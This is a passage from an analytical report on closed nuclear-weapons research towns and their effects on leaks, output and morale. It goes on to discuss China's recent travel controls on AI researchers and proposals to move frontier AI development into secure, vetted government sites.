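All three states also had believable explanations for the visible parts of their programs. Israel said its reactor was for research, South Africa said its enrichment plant was commercial, and Pakistan said its program was peaceful. These explanations worked better when powerful foreign governments preferred not to challenge them. The United States cut off aid to Pakistan over enrichment in 1979, but began negotiating to restore the aid after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan later that year. Pakistan could continue its program even though it was no longer secret.

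Keeping the team small is much easier when a project is building something already known to be possible, while cover stories and diplomatic protection can help even if the work is original. Los Alamos had to bring together specialists from many fields because nobody knew which problems would turn up. South African engineers started with published research and chose a type of bomb simple enough that they never tested one. Pakistan had the designs Khan brought from Europe, and Israel had French help. Managers who know roughly how a device works can also divide the job into narrow tasks, so fewer people need to understand the whole.

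South Africa's most original work was probably its enrichment process. The Institute for Science and International Security credits it mainly to South African scientists, who spent years on trial and error, although outsiders often attributed it to a German design. The government had to make the enrichment work public in 1970 because too many people knew about it. The lack of an existing design was not the only reason for the disclosure, since a large enrichment plant would have been hard to hide in any case. The bomb designers, who had much less to invent, stayed hidden in a building labeled "Workshop."

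## What the cases show about leaks, output and morale

Los Alamos tested a bomb 28 months after Oppenheimer arrived, and Sarov took 40 months. Israel, which had no closed city, took about ten years to assemble its first devices. The programs differed in much more than whether they had a closed city, so these times alone don't show that closed cities speed up the work. In the comparison below, a question mark means an entry is disputed, rough or dependent on the choice of starting date.

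| Case | Peak population or staff | Who knew the purpose | Main restriction | Main reward | Known leaks | Time to first weapon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Alamos | 8,200 residents at the end of 1945, later about 10,000 | The scientists; many soldiers and technicians did not (?) | Limits on travel and outside contact | The work itself, cheap housing | Four spies | 28 months |
| Oak Ridge | 75,000 residents (?); another count gives 61,000 | A small minority (?) | Compartmentalization | Wages | One spy | Supplied uranium for the bomb dropped on Hiroshima |
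| Sarov | Just under 100,000 today; Soviet-era peak unclear (?) | Unclear (?) | Confinement to the town until the mid-1950s | Pay, food, housing | No known spy | 40 months |
| Qinghai | 30,000 staff and guards (?) | Few (?) | Assignment to the site, secrecy even from relatives | A national cause (?) | None known from staff | 74 months |
| Israel (Dimona) | 2,700 staff (?) | Unclear; few could enter the underground plant (?) | Access to the plant | Unclear (?) | Vanunu | About 10 years (?) |
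| South Africa (Circle) | 300 staff | Unclear; about half worked on weapons (?) | Access to the building, citizenship rules | Unclear (?) | None known from staff | Over 6 years from Circle's opening to its first bomb that met specifications (?) |
| Pakistan (Kahuta) | Unclear (?) | Unclear (?) | Compartmentalization, which did not bind the director | Status and a free hand for the director | Khan's network | 22 years from Khan's return to the first tests in 1998; a usable weapon probably came much earlier (?) |

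The times to a first weapon are hard to compare because they are measured from different stages of the work. Los Alamos opened when other American laboratories were already working on the bomb, whereas Israel's ten years include building a reactor. Sarov's designers had Fuchs's description to work from. The United States and the Soviet Union were also much richer than the three countries that had no closed cities.

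Plant 221 in Qinghai was at least as isolated as Sarov, yet China, which went through a famine and lost Soviet help, took almost twice as long as the Soviet Union to test a bomb. Among the closed towns, speed seems to have depended heavily on resources and on what the designers already knew.

### What came with the fence

States that built closed towns also funded them heavily, sent them some of the country's best specialists and gave them priority for scarce materials. Any of these advantages could explain a quick success, and they usually came together, so it is hard to tell how much closure itself contributed. Comparing sites within one country helps only a little, because Los Alamos and the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago did different work, and Sarov's rival at Snezhinsk was also closed.

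The list of cases is also skewed toward successful programs. Historians study these seven because they produced bombs. An enclave that spent ten years on a weapon that never worked would have attracted less interest and probably left fewer public records.

Some enclaves are missing from the cases because researchers can't pinpoint them. Schweiger, Stepanov and Zacchia (2020), in *The long-run effects of R&D place-based policies*, tried to list every Soviet "science city", a middle-sized town that the government built or developed around research facilities. They found 95, but four of these appear in public sources only under Soviet postal names, such as Omsk-5 and Perm-6, and their exact locations are still unclear.

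These gaps distort the record in different directions. Because failures are missing, enclaves look more productive than they were. They also look leakier, since a place that kept its secret completely would not be on anyone's list. But spies whom nobody caught make the known enclaves look more secure than they were.

### Leaks

The firmest conclusion is that none of the seven programs stayed hidden from every foreign government while it was running, whether its sites were open or closed, strict or lenient. What went on inside the sites often stayed secret for longer.

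It is hard to say whether open discussion caused more leaks than compartmentalization. Los Alamos had more known spies than Oak Ridge, but Soviet intelligence had more reason to recruit bomb designers than calutron operators, so it would probably have concentrated on Los Alamos whatever the security rules. Compartmentalization plausibly limited what most workers could give away, though not what Koval or Khan could.

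Sarov has no known spy, but this is at best suggestive evidence that confinement prevents leaks. Residents also feared the secret police, and the CIA found it much harder to meet potential recruits in the Soviet Union than Soviet agents did in New York or Santa Fe.

The evidence is better on whether secrecy rules can keep technical ideas out of print. Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, studied a program that imposed secrecy without physically isolating inventors. In July 1940 Congress authorized the U.S. patent office to order inventors to keep their applications secret. Anyone who disobeyed could lose the patent and, from 1941, be imprisoned for up to two years. The office issued about 11,200 orders during the war, roughly one for every 25 patents filed, on inventions such as radar, cryptography and synthetic rubber. It lifted almost all of them on November 30, 1945.

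Gross collected 1,143 word stems that first appeared in the title of a patent filed between 1940 and 1945, and tracked how often they appeared in the text of other patents and in Google's scanned books. Before 1945, words from secret patents were used no differently from words from other patents. In 1945, use of the words from secret patents jumped and stayed higher. In the books, there was no such jump for new terms from patents that officials had considered for secrecy but left open.

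This is good evidence that the orders kept inventions out of public view, at least for a few years during a war. We can't tell from it whether spies got them anyway, because stolen drawings would not have appeared in a library. Gross also left out the Manhattan Project's patents, which the government kept secret for much longer. Together, his results and the cases support a limited but fairly confident claim that states can stop most people from publishing a secret but have much more trouble stopping the few who decide to hand it over.

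### Output

The same orders slowed other inventors. Officials had picked the more important inventions for secrecy, so comparing secret patents with ordinary ones would be misleading. Gross instead relied on nearly all the orders ending together, which meant that an application filed in 1940 might have been secret for years, while one filed in 1945 was secret for only months.

Among firms without contracts from Vannevar Bush's wartime science office, secret patents filed in 1945 were nearly 15 percent more likely to be cited later than those filed in 1940, after allowing for differences between fields and years. Most of the gap came from citations by inventions made three or four years after the original, and it faded after that. Gross interprets this as a missing generation of follow-on work, though other inventors eventually caught up.

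Firms that had a large share of their patent applications in a field ordered secret were more likely to stop patenting in that field, and the effect lasted through at least 1960. It was strongest among small firms and those with no government contract. Inventions ordered secret were also less likely to show up in product catalogs. About a tenth of the new chemical terms from ordinary patents appeared in the catalogs of Du Pont, the country's largest chemical manufacturer, but almost none of those from secret patents appeared in the 1944 and 1946 editions.

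Gross detected no loss of citations for inventions by the science office's own contractors. These firms had a government customer and could ask permission to share a secret invention with military suppliers and other trusted people. He did not test which mattered, but the result is consistent with the bargain at Los Alamos, where secrecy did less harm to people who could still talk to each other. Much of the harm may fall on outsiders who never learn about the secret work.

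Researchers inside an enclave can also suffer if they lose access to work done elsewhere. Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018), in *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, measured the effect of losing such access during the First World War, which split Western science into an Allied camp and a German-led one. Journals arrived late or not at all, organizers canceled international conferences, and after the war Allied scientists boycotted their former enemies. Citations to recent research from the other camp fell by about 85 percent relative to citations to research from home. Citations to the other camp's prewar research did not fall disproportionately, so scientists probably didn't know about the new work, rather than refusing to cite it.

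Iaria and colleagues then compared scientists who had relied on leading research from the other camp, such as American biochemists, with those who had relied on research from home, such as American biologists. The results imply that the biochemists' output of papers fell by about 30 percent relative to the biologists'. The affected scientists also produced less work that earned Nobel nominations and fewer new ideas that later appeared in patents.

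The losses were at least twice as large for scientists who had depended on the most cited 1 percent of research as for those who had depended on the top 3 or 5 percent. The more productive half of scientists also lost 5 to 15 times as much output, in absolute terms, as the less productive half. This is a problem for anyone planning an enclave, because such places recruit the best researchers.

Iaria and colleagues checked several other ways the war could have reduced output. They went through more than 6,500 obituaries and found that the scientists who relied on foreign work had not died at a higher rate. Excluding chemists, who did the most weapons work, did not change the results.

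The study is only indirect evidence about closed cities. It covers university scientists who published openly and lost access to incoming research, whereas an enclave mainly restricts what goes out. Residents of a secret town can often read foreign journals, but they lose the informal contact and criticism that never reach print, and nobody has measured the effect of that loss. The damage should also depend on where the best work is being done. Los Alamos had gathered many of the leading people, so its staff missed less than staff at a laboratory trying to catch up.

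Isolation can also push research in unusual directions. After 1914, the titles of papers from the two camps grew less alike. *Selling the Stock, Not the Cream* (2026) argues that decades of comparative isolation gave Soviet scientists distinctive expertise, and that American employers paid a premium for it in the 1990s until the supply ran out. The paper interprets emigrants' careers and does not test the effects of isolation. It also covers a whole country's science, most of which took place outside closed towns.

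Schweiger and colleagues provide the most direct numbers on Soviet research towns. They matched 79 municipalities containing science cities with similar places that had none, using location, climate, past population, industry and other traits. Soviet leaders chose the sites largely for secrecy and ease of control, with little thought for economic promise, so the comparison is more credible than it would be for most technology clusters.

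In 2010, the share of residents with degrees was about 4.5 percentage points higher in the science cities than in the places they were matched with. From 2006 to 2015, each science city also produced the equivalent of eight or nine more European patent applications than its match. That gap fell to about three and a half applications when 14 cities that the Russian government had started supporting again in the 2000s were excluded. The government may have revived research in those cities, or it may have picked the strongest ones to support. The education gap was smaller among people born after 1965 but persisted, so it was not due only to elderly Soviet scientists who had stayed.

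*Innovation in Russia*, a separate study of the country's regions, also found that having Soviet-founded science cities strongly predicts patenting today. Schweiger and colleagues reached the same broad conclusions in the 2022 published version of their paper.

These results show the effect of adding research to a town, so they are not evidence that closed cities work. Only about a fifth of the science cities in the data were closed, and Schweiger and colleagues matched those with other closed towns, typically ones that had military bases but no research. The analysis excludes five closed science cities that had no suitable match, including four of the ten nuclear cities: Lesnoy, Seversk, Zelenogorsk and Zheleznogorsk.

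In a more relevant check, they compared cities built for top-secret military work, in nuclear science or in aviation and rockets, with the other science cities. They found no statistically significant difference in patents, population or night-time light, which they used as a measure of economic activity. The difference in the share of graduates was borderline. If secrecy had greatly helped or harmed a town's long-run prospects, this comparison might have shown it. But the groups were small, and the check sorted towns by field of research, which is only a rough guide to how closed they were.

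Concentrating skilled people and money in one place can therefore create research capacity that lasts for decades, and the evidence for this is fairly strong. Moderate evidence suggests that cutting researchers off from outside work, or outsiders from theirs, reduces what they produce. Neither the cases nor these studies show that a fence by itself improves research, although it may help in unmeasured ways, such as by removing distractions.

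### Morale

As volunteers, Oppenheimer's recruits were able to bargain over their conditions, while the staff whom the state assigned to Plant 221 had no comparable way to get their complaints acted on. Both workforces produced bombs, so poor treatment does not reliably stop a program, at least over a few years.

The length of the project also mattered. People will put up with a lot during a short emergency, but a permanent town has to offer a life they would choose even without an emergency. Both Los Alamos and the Soviet cities became freer and more comfortable over time.

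As far as the surviving accounts show, nobody surveyed morale systematically in the wartime towns, so the best measurements come from isolated Antarctic stations. Palinkas's *On the Ice* summarizes studies of more than 1,100 Americans who spent the winter at these stations, where darkness and weather prevent travel for six months or more. Of the people interviewed in 1989 at McMurdo, the largest American station, 64 percent reported trouble sleeping, 62 percent had felt depressed, and about half had problems with concentration or memory.

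Most of these symptoms were mild. Around 5 percent of those who stayed the winter had a psychiatric disorder serious enough to need treatment. That is no higher than the rate among Americans generally, but everyone had passed a psychiatric screening before leaving.

Relationships also deteriorate. *The role of circadian phase in sleep and performance during Antarctic winter* tracked expedition members from month to month. In April, 96 percent thought their team was at least moderately cohesive, but by September only 58 percent did. The share reporting at least moderate personal conflict rose from 30 to 73 percent over the winter. General measures of depression and stress did not change, so people may have been coping reasonably well individually while getting along worse with each other. Palinkas found that crews split into cliques reported more depression, anger and fatigue than crews with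 one central group and more loosely connected members around it.

Picking people who will cope is difficult. Palinkas and Suedfeld (2020), in *Psychosocial Issues in Isolated and Confined Extreme Environments*, recommend better screening, along with training and changes in how organizations run their missions. But among 119 people who wintered in 1989, only their level of depression before they left independently predicted depression late in the winter. In an earlier group of 657 men, colleagues and supervisors rated those with a strong need for achievement as less socially compatible, so ambitious researchers may be harder to house together than one would expect from their records.

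Many people still enjoy the experience. USC's *Polar Expeditions Take Toll on Mental Health*, a summary of another review by Palinkas and Suedfeld, cites a survey in which Australians in Antarctica reported far more positive experiences than negative ones. Americans who spent a winter there also had fewer hospital admissions afterwards. Los Alamos veterans could therefore be sincere in their fond memories even if many were miserable at the time.

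Polar stations are a poor match for weapons towns. McMurdo had about 200 people in winter and the South Pole station about 50. They lived in the dark and without the families who made Los Alamos and Sarov resemble ordinary towns. Cold and lack of daylight probably cause some of the symptoms, though the crews found isolation and confinement harder to bear than the physical conditions. The studies make it likely that conflict would grow in a small, closed research group whose members could not get away from each other. They are much weaker evidence about a town of thousands, where residents could avoid colleagues after work and go home to their families.

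## China's travel controls on AI researchers

China's leading AI researchers live in ordinary cities and mostly work for private companies. Since 2025, some of them have reportedly needed permission to go abroad. This is a current example of a state limiting researchers' movements without building a closed city like Plant 221. Two regulations that took effect in 2026 are public, but the most important control, a requirement that certain people get approval for every foreign trip, is known only from reporters' unnamed sources.

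### From advice to approval

On February 28, 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities were telling top AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid traveling to the United States. Many accounts date the advice to March, which had already begun in Asia. *China tells its AI leaders to avoid US travel over security concerns* (Timsina, 2025) reports two of the officials' reasons: travelers might reveal confidential information about China's progress, and the United States might detain an executive as a bargaining chip.

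GZERO Media's *China warns AI executives over US travel* reports that the warnings came from officials in Beijing, Shanghai and Zhejiang province, and that China had not officially banned travel. But some people were already treating such advice as an order. The Standard's *China tells its AI leaders to avoid US travel over security concerns* (2025) reports that the founder of a major AI startup canceled an American trip in 2024 on instructions from Beijing.

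Stricter controls soon followed at DeepSeek, a Zhejiang company whose R1 model had attracted worldwide attention that January. NDTV's *DeepSeek Asks Staff Not To Leave China, Takes Away Passports* relays a report by the technology publication The Information that DeepSeek's parent company, the hedge fund High-Flyer, was holding the passports of key employees, especially in research and development, to stop them from leaving the country without approval.

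It is unclear who ordered the travel restrictions at DeepSeek. The Asia Business Daily's *Confiscation of Employees' Passports, Ban on Overseas Travel* says in one sentence that the government took the passports and in another that High-Flyer did. The Decoder's *China's Deepseek reportedly restricts employee travel amid AI security concerns* treats both the source of the restrictions and the number of people affected as unconfirmed. DeepSeek had only about 130 employees at the time, so the restrictions probably affected few people.

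News accounts also disagree about when the DeepSeek controls began. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms*, published in May 2026, says they started "earlier this year", in March. The year is probably wrong. The same article says staff began giving up their passports shortly after R1 appeared and around the time of the Wall Street Journal's report, both in early 2025. The Asia Business Daily also reported on the passports on March 22, 2025.

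The confusion may come from a change in 2026. On May 26, Bloomberg reported that government agencies had begun requiring some people at private firms, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, to get approval before going abroad. The most likely sequence is that High-Flyer held employees' passports from about March 2025, and the government started its own approval system for a wider group the following year.

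### Who needs permission

*China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*, a Bloomberg story carried by The Straits Times, reports that officials choose people more by how important they think each person is to the country than by seniority or employer. Those notified include startup founders, researchers and executives. Some private-sector engineers already had to report their foreign travel plans, but they did not necessarily have to wait for an answer.

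China has long imposed travel limits on nuclear scientists, prominent university researchers and executives of state-owned companies. Applying them to employees of private firms is unusual. An engineer who joined a startup had not agreed to the restrictions of a state weapons laboratory, and officials can add people to the list of restricted employees after they are hired.

In late September, Bloomberg reported that the controls now covered families. The spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives need approval even for short trips, according to The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026). Officials had already notified several people and planned to add more over time. An executive whose family is still in China has a strong reason to return from an approved trip, so the family restrictions make the original control more effective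 without keeping the executive at home.

Nobody outside the government seems to know how many people are on the list, or which jobs can get someone added. Bloomberg's sources did not name the agencies that grant approval. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology did not answer Bloomberg's questions for either story, and Alibaba and DeepSeek did not comment on the first. Many other outlets repeated the May report, but they relied on Bloomberg and so add little confirmation.

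The Next Web reports that several firms are asking top researchers to hand over their passports, and that the number of people affected is growing toward several thousand. Bloomberg mentions held passports only at state-owned enterprises and gives no total. It is safer to conclude only that an approval system exists and covers at least some prominent people at private firms.

### The Manus case

The best-known people the authorities have stopped from leaving are two co-founders of Manus, an AI company that began in China and moved to Singapore. The American company Meta agreed to buy Manus for about $2 billion. In March 2026, the Financial Times reported that China had barred the two men from leaving while it reviewed the deal, according to Herald Business' *China tightens exit rules to curb technology and talent outflows*. In April, the Chinese government demanded that Meta undo the purchase.

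Bloomberg's sources said the approval system was not necessarily linked to Manus. But the deal showed how a Chinese company could move its staff and expertise abroad and then sell itself to a foreign buyer. Limits on individual trips are a clumsy way to prevent that. The government also needed rules for companies, and it published some that summer.

| Measure | In force | What needs permission or can lead to a ban | Who decides |
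|---|---|---|---|
| Approval list | Since earlier in 2026 | Any foreign trip by a listed person, and by some of their relatives | Unnamed government agencies |
| Outbound investment regulation | July 1, 2026 | Moving controlled technology abroad through staff, training or advice | The investment and commerce authorities, with others |
| Exit and entry regulation | September 15, 2026 | Breaking technology export rules in a way that may endanger security | The commerce authorities and others |

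### The outbound investment rules

China's State Council, its cabinet, published the Regulation on Outbound Investment on June 1, 2026. Article 13 contains the rules on technical staff. The unofficial translation in Geopolitechs' *The End of "Business Only" Overseas Expansion* lists four ways a company might transfer technology through people: sending technical staff abroad, organizing people to work there, giving technical guidance across borders, and arranging training overseas.

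The restrictions depend on what the staff know and will pass on. Suppose a Chinese AI company wants to send ten engineers to Singapore to rebuild one of its systems. If Chinese law prohibits exporting the technology, the company cannot send them for this work. If the law only restricts exports of it, the company needs authorization. Article 13 does not stop the engineers from going if the technology is in neither category, or if they are going on vacation.

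The Nation, a Thai newspaper, describes the rule as a ban on companies in sensitive industries transferring technical staff without approval, which is broader than the translated text. But The Nation is probably right that the rule targets what it calls "Singapore-washing," in which a Chinese company moves its operations or staff to Singapore before seeking foreign money.

Before this, some Chinese investors may have thought such moves were in a legal gray area, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). Regulators had focused on formal transfers such as licenses, patents and source code. Morrison Foerster's *China's ODI Rules Just Changed* (2026) notes that the older rules did not explicitly cover relocating engineers or moving a research project abroad. Under the new rules, moving the people who know a method can count as exporting it.

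Lawyers disagree about whether Article 13 applies when nobody is making an investment. Morgan Lewis' *Regulation on Outbound Investment* (2026) says it could cover a licensing deal that includes engineers, even if the Chinese company takes no stake in the foreign business. But the translation in China Briefing's *What China’s New ODI Rules Mean for Multinational Companies* (2026) begins "When carrying out outbound investment activities", which suggests a narrower scope. Geopolitechs' translation omits these words. The difference would matter to a researcher who simply takes a job at an American laboratory, since taking a job is hard to describe as an investment.

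A company that breaks the regulation can be fined 0.1 to 1 percent of the investment and banned from investing abroad for one to three years. The people directly responsible can be fined about $3,000 to $14,800. Such a fine is a small deterrent for a leading AI researcher. *Chinese AI experts in private firms now required to secure approval* (Tom's Hardware) reports that Meta has offered bonuses of $100 million to hire experts from other companies.

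Work on the regulation probably started before the Manus case did. Officials said that drafting took more than a year, and the State Council had put the subject on its 2025 legislative agenda. Some observers have suggested that the case prompted the regulation, and it may have added urgency.

### Exit bans

The Regulation on Exit and Entry Administration, issued in July 2026, carries a much heavier penalty for individuals. Article 4 lets the authorities stop Chinese citizens from leaving the country if they break technology export rules in a way that may endanger China's industrial or technological security. The National Law Review's *China Links Export Controls to Exit Bans* (2026) notes that the regulation sets no time limit on these bans and that people may get no notice before they try to travel.

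Article 13 and Article 4 can be used together. An engineer who helps move a controlled project to Singapore without authorization may have broken the technology export rules, and that violation could justify an exit ban. When the regulation took effect, there was no detailed guidance on how officials would decide such a case.

The Chinese government says critics have misread the exit rules. In Global Times' *New exit-entry rules facilitate lawful cross-border travel, won’t restrict normal activities* (2026), the immigration administration says the rules will not affect ordinary tourism, study or business. An unnamed professor at a police university adds that Article 4 requires both a violation and a possible danger to security, so it does not cover normal academic exchanges.

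The professor's reading fits the text, but it leaves a lot to officials' judgment. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, told AFP that security and criminal activities "can be vaguely defined and easily adjusted". He says in The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) that outsiders will learn how China uses the power only once there are cases. The government's defense also doesn't address the approval list, which reportedly covers people because of their importance, whether or not they have done anything wrong.

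### Effects on researchers

Most published claims about the controls' effects are predictions. Bloomberg's May story suggested that the controls could make it harder for Chinese AI firms to recruit and keep staff, and that ambitious engineers might go abroad earlier in their careers. Tom's Hardware made a similar prediction and added that Chinese researchers already living abroad might not return. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, said in Information Age's *China restricts travel of AI experts amid tech war* that China had done well at bringing people home, but that their trips back might now be "one way journeys".

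These predictions are plausible because the approval list gives researchers a reason to leave before they are put on it. A promising 25-year-old can still go to California, but might not be able to at 30 if her work goes well. The controls could therefore keep today's leading researchers in China while reducing the supply of future ones. Researchers who have already left also have a good reason not to visit, since they could be banned from leaving again.

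The Next Web reports that the migration of AI talent to the United States has fallen by 89 percent since 2017. The reported travel controls can't have caused most of that drop, because most of the period came before any of them. Even a fall in 2026 would be hard to attribute to the controls without knowing who was on the list, since salaries and American visa policy also affect where people work.

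A researcher on the list would need approval to attend a conference abroad. If officials usually grant it, the main effect may be delay, and attendance would hardly change. If they often refuse, or people stop asking, the researchers whom the government considers most valuable would lose out. Iaria and colleagues found that leading scientists lost the most when the First World War cut them off from foreign work. Chinese AI researchers are much less isolated, because they can read foreign papers as soon as they appear online.

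China also attracts researchers with money and status, which could outweigh the controls for some people. In *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy*, published by the Australian Institute of International Affairs, Alexander Yen gives the example of Song-Chun Zhu, who left the University of California, Los Angeles in 2020 to run a well-funded AI institute in Beijing. Zhu returned before the reported controls began, so his choice does not show whether researchers would accept the current controls. Yen warns researchers to remember Deng Jiaxian, a physicist at the Qinghai base who returned to China after 1949 and later suffered in the Cultural Revolution.

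In *China restricts travel for top AI talent* (Nusca, 2026), Damien Ma, who directs the Carnegie Endowment's China center, says that "carrots are more important than sticks" for keeping people. The Soviet closed cities used both rewards and restrictions. China's approval system has no reported bonus or apartment attached, so any reward has to come from what the companies already pay and from the work itself.

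### Which of the six controls apply

The main controls are limits on travel across China's border. Bloomberg's reports do not describe any restriction on where AI researchers can travel or live inside the country. These limits are much milder than confinement in Sarov in 1950, though the family rule gives them some of the same force.

Two of the other controls, limits on communication and the selection of people, are partly present in China. Article 13 limits communication when an engineer in China guides a foreign team in using controlled technology, even if nobody travels, but this does not amount to censoring researchers' private mail. The weapons programs investigated recruits before letting them see secrets, whereas Chinese officials are picking out people who already know secrets.

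The remaining three controls are part of how a workplace or town is designed. The researchers work in large cities, with no guarded perimeter around their homes, and neither regulation requires companies to compartmentalize their research. Companies may do so anyway, as many businesses with trade secrets do.

This combination can make it hard for an important researcher to emigrate or to meet a foreign recruiter abroad. It does much less to stop a spy from meeting the same researcher in Hangzhou, or a hacker from copying model weights over a network. Researchers who are allowed to travel also still take what they know with them, as Fuchs did.

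DeepSeek had released R1 openly before the passport reports appeared, so holding employees' passports could not have kept that model from foreigners. Employees who went abroad could still have taken with them unpublished methods and the ability to build the next model.

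## Proposals to move frontier AI development into secure government sites

China's reported travel controls apply to particular people wherever they live and work, whereas proposals to move frontier AI development into secure sites would first secure the workplace and then add controls on the people inside it.

The proposals differ most in how much of a researcher's life would take place in guarded areas. With secure rooms, staff do sensitive work in a SCIF and live in ordinary neighborhoods. On a secure campus, the whole laboratory is inside a guarded perimeter, possibly far from any city, but staff still live outside it. In a residential enclave such as Los Alamos or Sarov, the perimeter also encloses their homes. None of the main proposals openly calls for a residential enclave, although one would put laboratories in places so remote that an enclave might result.

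### Who would work in a sealed room

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, an influential series of essays on the race to build AGI, in June 2024. OpenAI had recently fired him, allegedly for leaking sensitive information, after he wrote an internal memo criticizing the company's security. He expected China to commit billions of dollars and thousands of people to stealing American AI secrets once it understood what AGI was worth.

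Aschenbrenner wanted all research personnel to work from a SCIF, a secure facility for handling classified information. They would need security clearances, and no one could run code without others signing off. The data centers would have no connection to outside networks and would be as well guarded as the most secure military bases. He thought only the government could provide this level of security, because a company can't vet its employees as intensively or threaten them with prison for leaking.

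An isolated site can prevent some kinds of theft. Aschenbrenner cites a former Google engineer who, according to his indictment, pasted source code into the Notes application on his company laptop, converted the notes to PDF files and uploaded them to an account outside Google's network. That method would have failed on a computer with no outside connection, although the engineer could still have left with whatever he remembered.

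Aschenbrenner calls RAND's report the best public guide to protecting model weights, but its lead author, Sella Nevo, envisions a much smaller group working in sealed rooms. In AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025), Nevo said that putting a whole organization in a SCIF was "very, very far from what's actually being suggested". Most work at an AI laboratory does not require direct access to the full weights of the best models, so SL5's extreme requirements would affect only the small groups who work directly on those models.

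AI Frontiers later corrected the article, which had wrongly reported Nevo as saying that any Manhattan Project for AI would need SL5. He thinks a project would need SL5 only if it were so strategically important that it had to withstand a rival state's top-priority operations.

Many of the SL5 measures apply to machines, such as storing the weights on a completely isolated network, disabling most communication in hardware, inspecting devices regularly, and adding noise or time delays so that nobody can work out what a computer is doing from its power use or emissions. A former cyber operative of Mossad, the Israeli intelligence service, described meeting the standard as "really hard".

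Nevo and Aschenbrenner disagree about who should work in a sealed room largely because Aschenbrenner wants to protect algorithmic secrets as well as model weights. The weights are a file, and a laboratory can function with few people able to read it. Aschenbrenner considered the algorithmic secrets more urgent to protect in 2024, and he estimated that thousands of people across the leading laboratories had access to the most important ones.

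He also thought that probably only dozens of people at a laboratory needed to know the key details of any one breakthrough. To protect a single breakthrough, a laboratory could put only those people in sealed rooms. But it may make many breakthroughs, each known to a different group, and the groups together could include most of the research staff. This may be why he wanted all the research staff in a SCIF, though he did not give a reason.

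Aschenbrenner also cites quantitative trading firms as an example of secrecy without a sealed site. People at these firms told him that they could destroy their firm's advantage by talking to a competitor for an hour, yet the firms keep their secrets. He thinks AI companies could copy the firms' secrecy practices right away to protect themselves against ordinary commercial spying, but he doubts that these would be enough against a determined state.

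### Moving the laboratory out of the city

The proposal closest to a new Los Alamos comes from Harris and Harris, two brothers who run Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the U.S. government on AI and security. In *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), they asked what a government-backed effort to build superintelligence would need. They spent a year on the question and interviewed more than 100 specialists, including AI researchers, intelligence officers and former special forces soldiers. Perrigo notes in *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* that, despite their hawkish tone, they argue neither for nor against starting such a project.

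The first argument for remote sites is that a valuable idea can leak easily. Current and former researchers at AI companies have said that a single algorithmic insight could make training ten times more efficient, and that one expert could explain it to another in ten minutes. A spy with a laser microphone can listen from outside the building, and in a crowded city this surveillance is easy to disguise as normal business.

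Harris and Harris therefore recommend moving research, including work on algorithms, to new buildings on undeveloped land far from cities. They would put the data centers on similar land, for example in the middle of the country, where a physical attack would also harm fewer bystanders. Several teams studying whether an existing data center could be made secure enough had tentatively concluded that it could not.

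Harris and Harris admit that moving to a secure site would make recruiting harder, because researchers used to life in San Francisco might refuse to live somewhere remote and work under close surveillance. They also expect security rules to slow down those who came, and they consider falling behind China for this reason as bad as falling behind because of theft. They want the government to help pay for tools that make secure work less cumbersome. They suspect that many of the best researchers would come anyway, because those researchers see building superintelligence as a calling, but they offer no survey or other test of this.

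Aschenbrenner also accepts slower research. He argues that the United States would be better off doing research at 90 percent of full speed and keeping the results than letting rivals steal everything. The 10 percent slowdown is his example, not a measurement.

Harris and Harris do not discuss housing. People who work far from any city need homes, shops and schools nearby, and the project's security officers would have to decide who else could live there and whether residents could have visitors. A remote AI campus might be much smaller than wartime Los Alamos, but its planners would face the same decisions.

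*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes a single international facility that would be the only place in the world allowed to develop advanced AI, though researchers would not necessarily have to move there. Member states would ban any training run elsewhere that used more than 10^24 (a trillion trillion) calculations. The facility might be in a neutral country such as Singapore. Guards and biometric locks would protect it, and its sensitive systems would have no connection to outside networks.

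Hausenloy and colleagues describe a single facility but say researchers need not relocate to it, because they can work remotely. They do not explain how remote researchers would use computers that are cut off from outside networks. As an alternative, they suggest a network of fewer than ten laboratories, which they concede would involve compromises on security.

Intelligence specialists told Harris and Harris that links between data center campuses in different states would be too vulnerable, even over dedicated fiber. Cables from a distant research office would probably have similar weaknesses. If engineers can't secure those links, the researchers will have to work where the computers are. Better encryption or monitoring of the links would reduce the need to relocate them.

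### Vetting, monitoring and quitting

Some of the proposed controls would extend into researchers' private lives. Harris and Harris describe vetting that covers a person's full travel history and where their relatives live. After vetting, the project would continuously monitor staff and their communications, and might require them to hand over personal phones and laptops for review. A phone can reveal much more about someone's life than the letters that censors read at Los Alamos.

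Hausenloy and colleagues would add "lifestyle monitoring", noting that nuclear facilities watch their scientists' finances, psychological fitness and personal connections. Aschenbrenner wants constant monitoring and regular tests of employees' integrity.

A government can do much of this without a closed site. After Edward Snowden leaked secrets from the National Security Agency in 2013, the agency began treating every employee as a possible risk. Anne Neuberger, who was then its chief risk officer, told AI Frontiers that two authorized people have to approve high-risk tasks and that security staff look for abnormal behavior.

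Harris and Harris also want a new clearance system. Security professionals told them that the existing process for top secret clearances is too slow and ignores useful information, some of it public. They suggest that private firms could do the checks and the government could certify the results. An executive order could also let AI companies dismiss employees who fail the checks without facing wrongful termination lawsuits.

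Some proponents would expand a program that lets U.S. national laboratories hire foreigners and give them limited access to secrets. They say Chinese intelligence pressures people through relatives in China, so vetting would probably be hardest on researchers with family there.

Aschenbrenner's list includes "substantially reduced freedoms to leave", but he does not say whether he means leaving the building, the job or the country. A limit on foreign travel would resemble China's approval list. A ban on quitting would go further than Los Alamos did, since Edward Condon and Joseph Rotblat could leave. Aschenbrenner worried that a Chinese laboratory could pay $100 million to hire anyone who knew the secrets, so he probably meant job changes or foreign travel.

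Under the proposal by Hausenloy and colleagues, scientists would sign agreements that threatened them with prison for revealing classified information, and non-compete clauses would bar them from similar AI projects after they left. Because the same treaty would outlaw advanced AI development everywhere else, anyone who resigned would have to give up that kind of work.

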